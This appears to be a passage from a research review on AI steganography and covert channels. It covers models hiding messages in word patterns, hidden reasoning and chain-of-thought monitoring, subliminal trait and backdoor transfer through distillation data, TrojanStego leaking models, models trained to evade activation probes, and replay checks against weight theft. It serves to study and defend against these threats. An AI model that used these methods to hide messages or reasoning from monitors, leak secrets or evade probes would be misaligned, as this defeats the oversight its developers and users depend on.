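The models also hid the phrase in ways the instructions had not specified. The program found it in patterns of word lengths or initials in 706 answers, 675 of them from Gemini. The researchers had to read some of the answers before they knew to look for these patterns. The matches are unlikely to be chance, since a search of 1,500 answers for the wrong phrases found nothing. Adding the patterns to the program raised the share of Gemini's answers with a confirmed message from 42.8% to 71%. A filter that checks only for known schemes could therefore miss a large share of a model's messages.

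Answers looked much more suspicious with some patterns than with others. A language-model judge, shown only the request and the answer, scored Gemini's answers with hidden messages against clean ones from the same model. Its AUC was 0.98 for messages in word lengths but only 0.72 for one kind of pattern in initials. Some of the word-length texts are noticeably strained. One that uses 96 words to hide a 12-character phrase begins, "That old union was soon made the first league set out then". The two patterns were tested on partly different requests, so the pattern may not account for the entire difference. StegoGuard-LM, using very different methods, achieved about the same 0.72 on synonym messages.

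The experiments on receivers also show that models cannot always apply a rule they have been given. Tailor and colleagues gave two models 72 of Gemini's answers with improvised patterns. Given only the general code, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 phrases and GPT-5.4 mini recovered 16. After the researchers explained the exact pattern and where it began and ended, the totals rose to 57 and 30, but neither model could correctly list the hidden symbols in any of the 12 word-length texts. When given the correct symbols, GPT-5.4 mini reconstructed all 72 phrases.

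The main difficulty was careful counting, which an ordinary program does without mistakes. A judge with information about the likely schemes would therefore do better using a program to extract the symbols than reading the text alone.

Small edits may do little to stop a message. The researchers altered 58 of Gemini's answers so that each hidden phrase changed by one letter. Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only four times. For example, it turned "meeia molds us" back into "media molds us". An active warden who changes a few words could therefore damage the code and still leave the message readable.

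Weaker models often revealed the messages they were supposed to hide. In a separate test with eight kinds of code, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got only 9.3% of its messages through, and nearly three quarters of those succeeded because the message appeared openly in the answer.

### Whether the limits will last

*NEST* concludes that developers do not yet need to monitor AI agents for steganography, but should keep testing for the ability as models improve. This is reasonable for hidden reasoning but harder to accept for hidden messages, which several models can already pass without special training.

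The failures at hidden reasoning are fairly strong evidence in one respect, because Schulz and colleagues made the task easier than it would be in practice. They told the models what to do, supplied worked examples and used simple problems. But they applied reinforcement learning only to small and mid-sized models, and tested the most capable ones only with prompts. Under the same kind of prompting or reinforcement learning, hidden reasoning appeared first in the more capable models.

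In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this difficulty as reassuring for safety. By November, the company was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Better text prediction and some design changes also improve models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support this expectation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

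If models get better at reasoning without writing anything down, they could have less need to hide reasoning in their text. The models that Schulz and colleagues tested could typically work out only three or four steps internally. A model that could manage 50 might reach a conclusion internally and then send it as a hidden message, and models are already good at sending hidden messages.

A judge that reads only finished answers can't determine whether a model is capable of hidden reasoning that it hasn't used. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, by Shiromani and colleagues (December 2026), proposed testing the model itself for this capability, using transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Such a test would not depend on a judge detecting anything odd in a text, and it could help a developer decide how far to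 trust a model's chain of thought. But a model that can reason secretly may never do so, and the test would not reveal which of its answers, if any, contained hidden reasoning.

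## Traits passed on through filtered training data

Text from a language model can change another model that trains on it, even if the text contains no message and nobody intended the change. Companies often train a new model (the student) on text written by an existing one (the teacher), which is called distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences, or its bad dispositions, from data on an unrelated subject. They called this *subliminal learning*.

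### From a love of owls to lists of numbers

In their main experiment, the researchers gave an ordinary model, the teacher, a system prompt, or standing instruction, telling it that it loved owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, it might add 654, 823 and 571. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists and asked it in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal.

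The student often gave the teacher's answer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on 10,000 number lists from the teacher with Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%, depending on the training settings. When the system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

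Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, for which a format check is not enough. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recreated these datasets and filtered them with a search for words connected with the animal and a language-model judge, GPT-4.1. They added seven new tasks, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. Each task transmitted at least some animal preferences. The summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes.

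Training on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers even if the teacher passed on no trait, so these studies need control students that learn from an unbiased teacher's lists. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes three of the original researchers, has particularly informative controls. The team altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess environment where hacking the game was the only way to win. Students trained on its number lists tried to hack 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of teachers altered in random ways, did so in at most 7.3%. Neither training on numbers in itself nor damage to the teacher can therefore explain the cheating.

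The same team passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, which learned from number lists alone, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, but never for prompts with a man's name or no name.

The chess and backdoor students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step as well as from the numbers it wrote, which gave them an advantage. When the backdoor student learned only from the written numbers, passing on the backdoor took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French at most 17% of the time.

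### What an inspection of the data can find

A content classifier has nothing to flag in a list of three-digit numbers. According to Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues showed the data to language-model judges and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training. Neither method identified the trait, and people cannot see it in the data either.

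These lists must still differ from an unbiased model's, because otherwise training on them would have no special effect. In Cachin's terms, the divergence is above zero, unlike that of a perfect distribution-preserving method. An investigator with the original model and enough lists could in principle detect the difference. But other system prompts, including harmless ones, also shift the numbers, so finding a difference would not show that the data can pass on a preference, let alone which one.

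It is also unclear which statistic a filter should check. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's answers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so most of the signal seemed to lie in the order of the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got a different result with much smaller models. They replaced every number with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three versions of Pythia, a model with 160 million weights, and 5% to 36% in four versions of OLMo, which has a billion weights.

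Ordinary prose may reveal more of a hidden trait than numbers do. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. A judge that is told the preference removes any answer in which it detects even a subtle sign of it, yet students still acquire the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found faint traces the filter had missed, and that judges and people could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers.

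### Why the student has to resemble the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student models start with the same weights, a single small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about. This theorem helps explain how a student trained on numbers can pick up its teacher's preference for owls.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 1, shows how training on numbers can pass on a trait. The model's answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Raising a to 1.2 in the teacher increases its liking for owls and also changes its number answer from 2 to 2.2. The student, which still has the original weights, then trains to answer 2.2. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises each by 0.1. The student's liking for owls rises from 1 to 1.1, although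 it trained only on the number answer.

A student built differently gives the number answer 2 + b − a. It also starts at 2, but training it to reach 2.2 raises b and lowers a, so it ends up liking owls less.

In general, let δ be the small change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that describes how each weight affects the outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student reduces its squared error with a small step of size η, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The product of this change with the teacher's change is

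δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher. The product is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect its outputs for these prompts.

The theorem covers one small training step, whereas real training takes hundreds, and it gives the direction of the change but not the size of its effect on behaviour. It also does not rule out transfer between different models, but Cloud and colleagues found none when they tested for it. Dubiński and colleagues had a similar result with a teacher trained to count letters. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student from the same model from 27.3% to 44.1%. A different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

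Tang and colleagues tested the condition in more detail with versions of Pythia that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
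|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but without it the effect is usually tiny. One exception was a student in the last row that gained 61.1 points. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary text.

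Traits passed more easily between different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token. In this setup, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities include those for animal names, which a filter on the text does not remove. In a related test between two sizes of Pythia, the effect almost disappeared when the researchers left the animal names out of the training.

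In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that telling a teacher model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training a student on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why training on another model's numbers rarely has this effect. For animals such as giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to the original model did not change its favourite animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

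A single direction may not explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues optimised one directly for letter counting, but it produced no correct answers when the count was higher than any in its training examples, while their best student model got 11.1% right.

### Influence without a message

In Simmons's prisoners' problem, Alice and Bob had to agree on a rule before Bob could read the messages hidden in her letters. A teacher model with a preference for owls and the student model trained on its number lists share no rule or key, and neither has to intend to communicate. No procedure for reading the lists yields the word "owl". The lists have an effect only when someone trains a suitable model on them, so a person or chatbot that reads them is unaffected.

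Filtering training data can change a model's preferences even when no teacher model generated the data. In the preliminary work *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used uniformly random numbers. They calculated which numbers would push a model away from a chosen animal and skipped those during training, which changed the model's stated favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models.

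This is an extremely inefficient way to send information. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples to pass on a single trait. An attacker could still use it by publishing a harmless-looking dataset and waiting for somebody to train the right model on it. A filter that checks a chatbot's answers one at a time is poorly suited to stopping this, because the harm depends on whether thousands of those answers are later used to train a model.

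### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of one training technique, LoRA. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on, which uses fewer computing resources. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In their experiments, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt it had trained with.

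Feng and colleagues corrected the first part of this argument. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank, although small add-ons need larger steps. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not make up for a lack of new examples.

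The 87% figure is a best case, since the researchers picked the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. But their comparison shows that a failure to find the effect may be due more to the training settings than to the data. Results on Llama 3.1 also suggest this. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in that model, while Hadley and Gultepe, who used more data and different settings, raised its preference for the target animals to almost 100%.

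An auditor therefore cannot call a dataset safe without knowing how someone will train on it. The other data in the mix can also matter. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

Nobody has established how much this happens in commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues note that companies' datasets are larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap in meaning with the trait, which could strengthen the effect. However, their strongest results relied partly on restricting the add-on to certain parts of the model, which is not standard practice.

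### Defences

Changing the training data can stop a trait from being passed on. Hadley and Gultepe cite experiments in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal, much as it destroys messages that depend on exact words. Choosing a teacher from a different model family should also help, but the Pythia results show that this isn't guaranteed to work, and a company may want to distil from its own best model.

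Other defences act during training. One puts the instruction that produced the trait, such as "You love owls", into the student's training examples, so that the student needs to change less to fit them. Another skips the tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different ones. A third removes the direction that Blank's team identified. Egan and colleagues object that all of these require knowing the trait, and a developer who knew it could test for it instead.

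Their alternative, STIFLE, looks for what stays the same when one teacher writes about many subjects. They train the same base model separately on each dataset and compare the changes in its weights. Suppose that on three datasets the trait contributes changes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, while a useful skill contributes 1, 2 and 6. The skill's average change is 3 and the trait's is only 1, but the skill's changes vary far more. Dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

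In tests with animal preferences, subtracting some or all of this direction from a student's changes removed the preference without harming the student's performance on the task. Subtracting five to eight times as much made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. From those answers, the developer can learn which trait to look for.

STIFLE needs several datasets from the same teacher, and Egan and colleagues tested it on only one model, with small add-ons. It always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find. It also assumes the trait affects every dataset in much the same way. The researchers have not tested it on backdoors, which may break that assumption. Backdoors are also the traits a developer is most likely to miss when questioning the finished student.

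An investigator can also use the model itself to look for a hidden trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes teachers biased by adding a known direction to their internal activity, and reports that training on the resulting data could largely recover that direction. Hadley and Gultepe found a sign of it before any training, in the changes that the data would push the original model to make. This worked for teachers biased in the same way, which is not how a trait would normally arise in practice. Both methods also require the model's weights, which someone with only the dataset may not have.

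## Models trained to leak secrets, and detection from their internal activity

Banks, hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data may prefer to download a model and run it on their own isolated machines, so that their prompts never reach an outside company. Westphal and colleagues point out that this may still be unsafe, because the organisation sends out some of what the model writes. If an outsider has trained the model to leak, as in the TrojanStego attack, that text can carry secrets from the model's prompts. Replay on a second copy of the same download would not expose the leak.

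### How well the leak worked

Meier and colleagues trained two models with eight billion weights each, Llama 3 and Ministral, to hide a four-letter secret (32 bits) in the wording of an answer. Llama sent a new secret without mistakes 87% of the time on requests from its training set and 56% of the time on unfamiliar requests. An attacker who sees several answers with the same secret can combine them, and combining three raised Ministral's success rate from 78% to 97%.

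The prompts labeled each secret with the word "Key", but secrets in real documents are rarely labeled so clearly. When the researchers instead placed the secret in the middle of a long passage, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%.

In the paper's own test, annotators who knew that some texts contained a hidden message judged about 80% of single texts correctly, although the paper's summary describes the leak as able to evade human detection. When they saw a leaking and a clean answer side by side, they picked the leaking one 86% to 91% of the time. Odd spellings and capitals often revealed the leak, but an employee with no reason to look for them might well miss them.

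The leak was also easy to remove. After further training on about 1,500 harmless examples, the models got only 65% of the bits right and never sent a complete secret. After 7,000 examples, they did no better than chance. Thorough paraphrasing should work too, because the attacker needs the exact tokens.

Meier and colleagues knew of no such leak outside the models they had trained themselves, but other malicious models are in circulation. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker put Windows malware at the end of the model file and later changed the template that wraps each prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack the malware. A scanner can find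 both the malware and the changed template by examining the file. A trained leak is harder to find because it consists of slightly different weights, with no separate code.

### Whether a defender can read the message

Reading a secret out of the model's answers would give a defender much stronger evidence than an unusual word count. Westphal and colleagues therefore define payload recoverability, which measures how well someone without the attacker's key can read the secret. Its two parts are the share of hidden bits that a classifier predicts correctly from the tokens, and how accurately a classifier can turn those predicted bits into the secret. A scheme counts as unrecoverable if the bit predictions are right about half the time and the chance of getting the secret is negligible.

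TrojanStego scored 100% on both parts. A simple rule gave each token in the vocabulary a fixed bit, much like Alice and Bob's odd and even word counts, and the letters were turned into bits with a standard character encoding. The scheme had no secret key, so a classifier could learn all of it from examples.

Westphal and colleagues built a version in which a secret number determines what each token stands for. This lowered recoverability, and in most of their tests the models learned to leak more reliably. With LoRA training, for instance, Ministral sent 43% of complete secrets correctly, up from 24%.

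Someone might still be able to read a message with a low recoverability score, since the researchers tried only a few kinds of classifier. But the score can also overstate what a real defender could recover, because the researchers trained the classifiers on answers labelled with the correct hidden bits. A real defender couldn't supply those labels without knowing how the attacker converts letters into bits.

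### Why word statistics are weak evidence

A defender who cannot read the message can still use a steganalyzer to look for a change in the model's word statistics. Such a change is weak evidence, though, because harmless retraining also causes one.

Westphal and colleagues support this argument by calculating how little a model's token probabilities have to change to favour the token that carries the right bits. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.3 and the most likely token has 0.5. The smallest change that works makes them equally likely, at about 0.4 each. By Cachin's measure, the divergence between the original and altered distributions is only about 0.037 bits.

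The paper presents this as the rough figure for hiding ten bits in a token, but it is far too low. Ten bits require 1,024 groups of tokens, one for each possible string of bits, and the token with a probability of 0.3 belongs to only one of them. If the remaining probability of 0.2 is spread evenly over the 1,022 groups that contain neither of the top two tokens, the same formula gives about 1.8 bits for each of those groups, nearly 50 times the paper's figure. The argument is much sounder for one bit per token, which the experiments used, because there are only two groups and the most likely token is already in the right one about half the time.

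In those experiments, most of the leaking models wrote coherent text, and their word statistics stayed within the range that the researchers consider typical of heavy retraining. But models trained only to leak lost an average of 9 to 33 percentage points on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense, enough to put off many users. When the training also included ordinary examples, the LoRA versions lost only about 3 to 7 points and could still leak.

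### How an activation probe works

The defender has the model's weights, so he can also examine its internal activity. He can train a simple classifier, called an activation probe, to predict the secret from that activity.

The defender first invents secrets, so that he knows the right answers. Westphal and colleagues made up 1,000 four-letter secrets and attached them to simple requests, such as "write a short story". They had the model write 32 tokens in response to each prompt and recorded its activity at four layers. They then trained one classifier for each hidden bit at each layer, and did the same with the original model, which had not been trained to leak.

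For a recorded list of numbers h, such a classifier estimates the probability that the bit is 1 as

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c))).

Training sets the weights w and the constant c. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and c is −1, the sum in the inner bracket is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is about 82%. A real layer has thousands of numbers instead of two, but the calculation is the same.

At the final layer, the probes predicted 95% to 100% of the bits correctly in most of the leaking models, compared with about 60% in the original models. The results were less clear for one of the codes and for the version of Ministral in which training had adjusted all the weights. That version had also lost the most ability, so an organisation would be less likely to adopt it.

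High accuracy at the final layer is partly expected, because that layer determines the next token and the token carries the bit. These probes also require the defender to know the attacker's code. The researchers therefore trained another kind of probe to predict the secret itself, as the numbers the model uses to represent its letters. The probe's score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and true lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The score was 0.51 for one version of Llama whose training had included ordinary examples, compared with 0.18 for the original model.

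In a control experiment, the researchers scrambled the payload in a way that not even the attacker could undo. The probe for the secret itself still scored higher on the leaking models than on the originals, again except for the fully retrained Ministral. The bit probes distinguished leaking models from originals in only three of eight cases. A model's internal activity can therefore reveal this training even when nobody can recover the secret from the text.

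### Clean models carry secrets too

An accurate probe does not by itself show that a model is leaking a secret. Any model with a secret in its prompt may carry it through its layers, if only to obey an instruction not to mention it. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of an unaltered Qwen3-8B and asked for lists of random numbers. A probe identified the PIN's first digit 97.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

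The lists also contained faint traces of the PIN. The researchers removed every list that included the PIN, a rearrangement of it, or a number that differed from it by one digit. They then used the model's probabilities to work out which PIN would make the remaining lists most likely. About 20 lists were enough to identify 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities.

Commercial models have the same weakness, and an observer can exploit it without seeing their probabilities. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the harmless answers of eight such models. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, but did no better than chance on GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. They suggest that a model reveals a number by avoiding it. They also tried to infer facts about users, such as health conditions,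 from Opus's routine answers. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, a language-model judge found 8.2% of these facts and a classifier trained on Opus found 14%.

Stricter instructions do not reliably reduce leakage. A warning about leakage audits reduced the traces in Qwen's lists but did not remove them. With Opus, Fairoze and colleagues recovered 5% of the digits under a one-line instruction, but 64% under a detailed confidentiality policy.

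These accidental leaks are small. A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits, and Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about 20 lists to recover one about half the time, whereas a TrojanStego model could send 32 bits in 32 tokens. Even so, a defender can't treat every trace of a secret as a sign of tampering, and has to check whether the suspect model reveals more than a clean one does on the same prompts.

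### Models trained against the probe

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could leak a secret without raising its probe score. They trained five models to hide four-character secrets, chosen from about 81 million possibilities. They used the earlier probe for the secret itself and a small neural network that can learn more complicated patterns. They set the threshold at each layer so that the original model would exceed it only 5% of the time. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a model only if its probe score exceeded the threshold at every layer they checked.

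At first, each probe missed one model, but together they caught all five. The researchers then trained the models further to make their internal activity reveal less about the secret. Afterward, both probes missed all five models, even though the neural network probe was not used in the training. The models also became better at leaking, and their average scores on six standard ability tests were only 1 to 8 percentage points below the original models' scores.

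| Model | Flagged at first by | Complete secrets sent at first | After evasion training | After evasion training, similar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Both probes | 40.0% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple probe only | 52.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Ministral 8B | Both probes | 61.5% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Neural network only | 51.5% | 68.3% | 66.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | Both probes | 37.5% | 58.2% | 52.3% |

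The last column comes from a test that restored detection. The researchers gave the models up to 2,000 prompts that followed the pattern "Can you help me [do] my [thing]?" and varied only in topic and secret. As the share of these prompts grew, both probes began to distinguish all five leaking models from the originals, while the models were still sending most of their secrets.

A simplified case shows why similar prompts help. Suppose a number in one layer is 1 if the secret bit differs from some feature of the prompt's wording, and 0 if they match. When the wording varies at random, the number is 1 half the time regardless of the secret bit, so a probe that reads only this number can't recover the bit. When every prompt has the same wording, the number depends only on the secret bit, so the probe can recover it. The researchers proved a more general result under simplified assumptions.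 If the wording can vary by fewer bits than the secret information contains, some of that information must show in the rest of the model's activity.

Making the prompts identical except for the secret goes too far. In a test that did this, even the original models revealed a great deal about the secret. Bhardwaj and colleagues also used nearly identical prompts, which may help explain why their probe did so well on a clean model.

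The evasion result depends partly on the strict rule for flagging a model. If a probe checks four layers, each with a 5% false-positive rate, requiring all four to exceed their thresholds keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. Requiring only one could raise it to as much as 20%, but might also catch some of the evasive models. A stronger probe could also help. Making the probe's neural network larger usually changed little, but a very large one did flag Phi-4.

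It is also uncertain how long the restored detection would last. The researchers trained the five models on varied prompts but did not then train them against the one-sentence test. An attacker who expected that test might do so. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one narrow kind of attack and defence.

### What the defender has to have

Probing requires the model's weights, or at least a way to record its internal activity while it writes. The organisation that runs the model has this access, but outsiders who receive the model's emails do not.

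The defender also needs a clean reference model. For a retrained version of Llama, this could be Meta's original. If the publisher conceals which model it started from, or trained its own from scratch, there may be no suitable reference. Even the right original is an imperfect reference, because harmless retraining might also change how a model represents secrets. The main experiments in both papers compare leaking models with untouched ones, so they don't show how often the probes would flag a model retrained for an honest purpose. An organisation could estimate this by retraining the original on harmless data several times and probing each version.

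Finally, the defender has to guess what the model might leak. The researchers knew the length of each secret and how the prompt would label it, but a hospital might worry about names, diagnoses or unpublished test results, which come in many forms. If the model leaks only when a prompt contains a particular label, and the defender's test prompts lack that label, the model may behave normally throughout the test.

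An organisation that lacks any of these can still reduce the risk without finding the leak. It can retrain the model on harmless examples, which removed the original TrojanStego leak but may not remove newer versions. It can also paraphrase the model's output before sending it out. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and sensitive records out of prompts used to generate public text. This works against both accidental and trained leaks, but it is impractical when the model needs the confidential material to write its answer.

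## Replaying the computation to check each word

Retraining a model on harmless examples doesn't stop an attacker who leaves the model unchanged and uses its server to smuggle out the weights. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, so the attacker has to spread them over an enormous number of answers. Replaying the computation can expose the attacker even if the hiding method preserves the model's output distribution.

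Companies can slow such a theft by capping how much data leaves their data centres. Rinberg and colleagues mention that Anthropic does this. But a cap on a chatbot's answers must be high enough for customers to receive them.

### How replay works

Before the server writes anything, a trusted system chooses the seed and commits to it, which means recording it so that nobody can change it. A log that the attacker cannot alter then stores the prompt, the answer and the model version. Later, a separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random and checks them with a trusted copy of the model.

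The verification server runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model together. At each position, it works out which token the seed should produce after the preceding words the server sent, and it counts a mismatch if the server sent a different token. If it wrote a new answer instead, a single different word, such as "quiet" where the original had "empty", could change the rest of the sentence and turn one mismatch into hundreds. Checking the finished answer is also 3 to 10 times faster than writing one, because the model can process all the positions at once.

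The commitment matters because an attacker who could choose the seed could leak the weights without changing any tokens. He could try 1,024 seeds, pick one whose honest answer happened to encode the next ten bits of the weights, and match the replay exactly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that he cannot choose the seed or keep restarting an answer until he gets a useful one.

The company only has to check a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry part of the weights, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the company will check, or they could hide the weights in the others.

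### Why honest answers sometimes fail the check

A replay isn't conclusive because two computers often don't get exactly the same result. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The order can depend on the type of graphics processor and on how many requests the server is handling at once.

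Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting produced 80 different answers.

These differences change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the sampler draws a random number for each candidate, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each candidate with exactly its probability at that temperature. The seed determines all the random numbers, so the verification server can recreate them.

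Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model assigns "quiet" twice the probability of "empty". On the trusted copy, rounding raises the score for "empty" by 0.002.

| Token | Score on the server | Random number | Total on the server | Total on the trusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 2.000 | 0.310 | 2.310 | 2.310 |
| empty | 1.307 | 1.002 | 2.309 | 2.311 |

The server produces "quiet" without tampering, but the trusted copy produces "empty", so the replay shows a mismatch. If the random number for "empty" had been −0.5, "quiet" would have won by about 1.5, and only a rounding error hundreds of times larger could have changed the result.

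The gap between the two highest totals, called the margin, therefore helps separate innocent mismatches from deliberate ones. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues examined honest answers from four models and found that roughly 10% to 40% of tokens failed to match where the margin was smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1% where it was widest.

Karvonen and colleagues used the margin to build a test called Token-DiFR, which scores each token by how far its total falls below the highest total. They developed it mainly to check whether companies that run other people's models do so correctly. More than 98% of tokens matched the replay exactly, and where one didn't, there were usually only two or three possible tokens. An attacker who wants his swaps to look like rounding errors therefore has few places to make them and few tokens to choose from.

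A mismatch can also come from a fault, not only from rounding or theft. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Replay could have caught it, but would not have shown whether it was a fault or an attack. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that Token-DiFR wrongly flagged models as malicious when their weights had only been rounded to four bits each, a common way to save memory.

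### A limit on what any attacker can send

Rinberg and colleagues described the theft as a game that does not assume a particular hiding method. The attacker receives a random string of n bits, which stands for part of the weights, and writes an answer. A warden who knows the seed inspects the answer. If he flags it, the attacker loses. Otherwise an accomplice reads it, and the attacker wins if the accomplice recovers every bit. The attacker knows the warden's rule and may agree on any code with the accomplice beforehand. A good rule seldom flags honest answers and leaves the attacker with little more than the 1 in 2ⁿ chance of winning by guessing.

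An attacker who wants to avoid detection can send only answers that the warden would accept. If there are N of these, his chance of winning exceeds guessing by at most

(N − 1) / 2ⁿ.

For example, if the warden would accept 2²⁰ different answers (about a million) and the attacker has to send 30 bits, he succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, whatever code he uses.

The same reasoning applies to each token. The attacker can send no hidden information at a position where the warden would accept only one token, and one bit where the warden would accept two. Without a warden, the attacker could choose any of the roughly 152,000 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's vocabulary, so each token could carry about 17 bits.

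The seed check gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of honest tokens in the Qwen experiments. Rinberg and colleagues therefore sorted tokens into three classes: safe tokens are plausible under the seed, suspicious tokens are implausible under the seed but still among the model's top candidates, and dangerous tokens are neither plausible under the seed nor among the top candidates. With a cutoff at the top eight candidates, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

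Researchers tested this replay check on four models with 500 prompts from real chatbot users. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it left at most 0.5% of the theoretical capacity for hidden messages, or about 0.09 bits per token, and a real attacker would probably achieve less. If the accomplice does not know the seed, a tighter limit of about 0.02 bits per token may apply. That figure assumes that 2% of positions allow two tokens each and the attacker has no time to search for answers with unusually many near ties.

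The 0.5% figure also depends on suspicious tokens staying rare. They made up less than 0.5% of the clean text in that result. An attacker who sent a suspicious token at every position could hide up to three bits per token without sending a dangerous one. The company therefore has to notice when suspicious tokens become too common, and Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how.

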